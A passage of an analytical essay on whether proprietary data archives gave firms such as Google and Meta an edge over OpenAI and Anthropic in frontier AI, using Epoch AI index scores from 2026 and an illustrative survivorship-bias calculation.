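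The gap between open and closed labs may widen if user data becomes more important. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs could pull ahead in some kinds of work by training directly on feedback from their users. A lab that releases its weights receives little of that feedback, because other companies run the model. This would be an advantage from proprietary data, but OpenAI and Anthropic are as well placed as Google to gain it.

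### Limits of comparing firms

A comparison of eleven firms can refute a general rule more easily than it can measure an effect. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top without a large archive, so a firm doesn't need one to get there. Meta had an archive, plenty of chips and a serious effort in 2025 but didn't reach the top, so that combination doesn't guarantee success. Distillation doesn't affect these conclusions much, because neither depends on the Chinese labs and a lab that is ahead of everyone else can't have got there just by copying a rival's model.

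It is harder to tell whether an archive helps, partly because the failures are missing from the record. Epoch AI's list for 2023 includes models from Baichuan, 01.AI, MosaicML and Stability AI, but none of these firms has an entry from 2025 or 2026. Other start-ups never built a model good enough to list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 start-ups without archives each had a 4% chance of reaching the top group, and five data-rich firms each had a 40% chance. On average, two firms of each kind would get there, so the top group would look evenly split even though each data-rich firm had ten times the chance of a start-up.

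Data-rich firms probably have better odds than the average start-up. Google and Meta both recovered within a year from bad models that few start-ups could have survived. But they also had money, chips and customers, which would help a struggling lab with or without an archive. A fair test would compare data-rich firms with equally wealthy firms that have no archive. There are hardly any of these apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which became wealthy because their models were good.

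The American firms still allow a rough check on how much proprietary data helps. In September 2026, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta were between 4.6 and 7.3 points behind OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. If their archives were worth 5 points each, or about four months of progress, all three would have been roughly 10 to 12 points behind without the archives, or eight to ten months. They would then have to be much worse than the two leaders at everything else, even though they can afford as many chips and hire from the same pool of researchers.

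This is possible, since large companies share some habits, such as slow decisions and competing projects, that could hold all of them back. But it seems more likely that the archives were worth a point or two. Google's return to the top in October doesn't change the estimate much, because Google was third again by late November.
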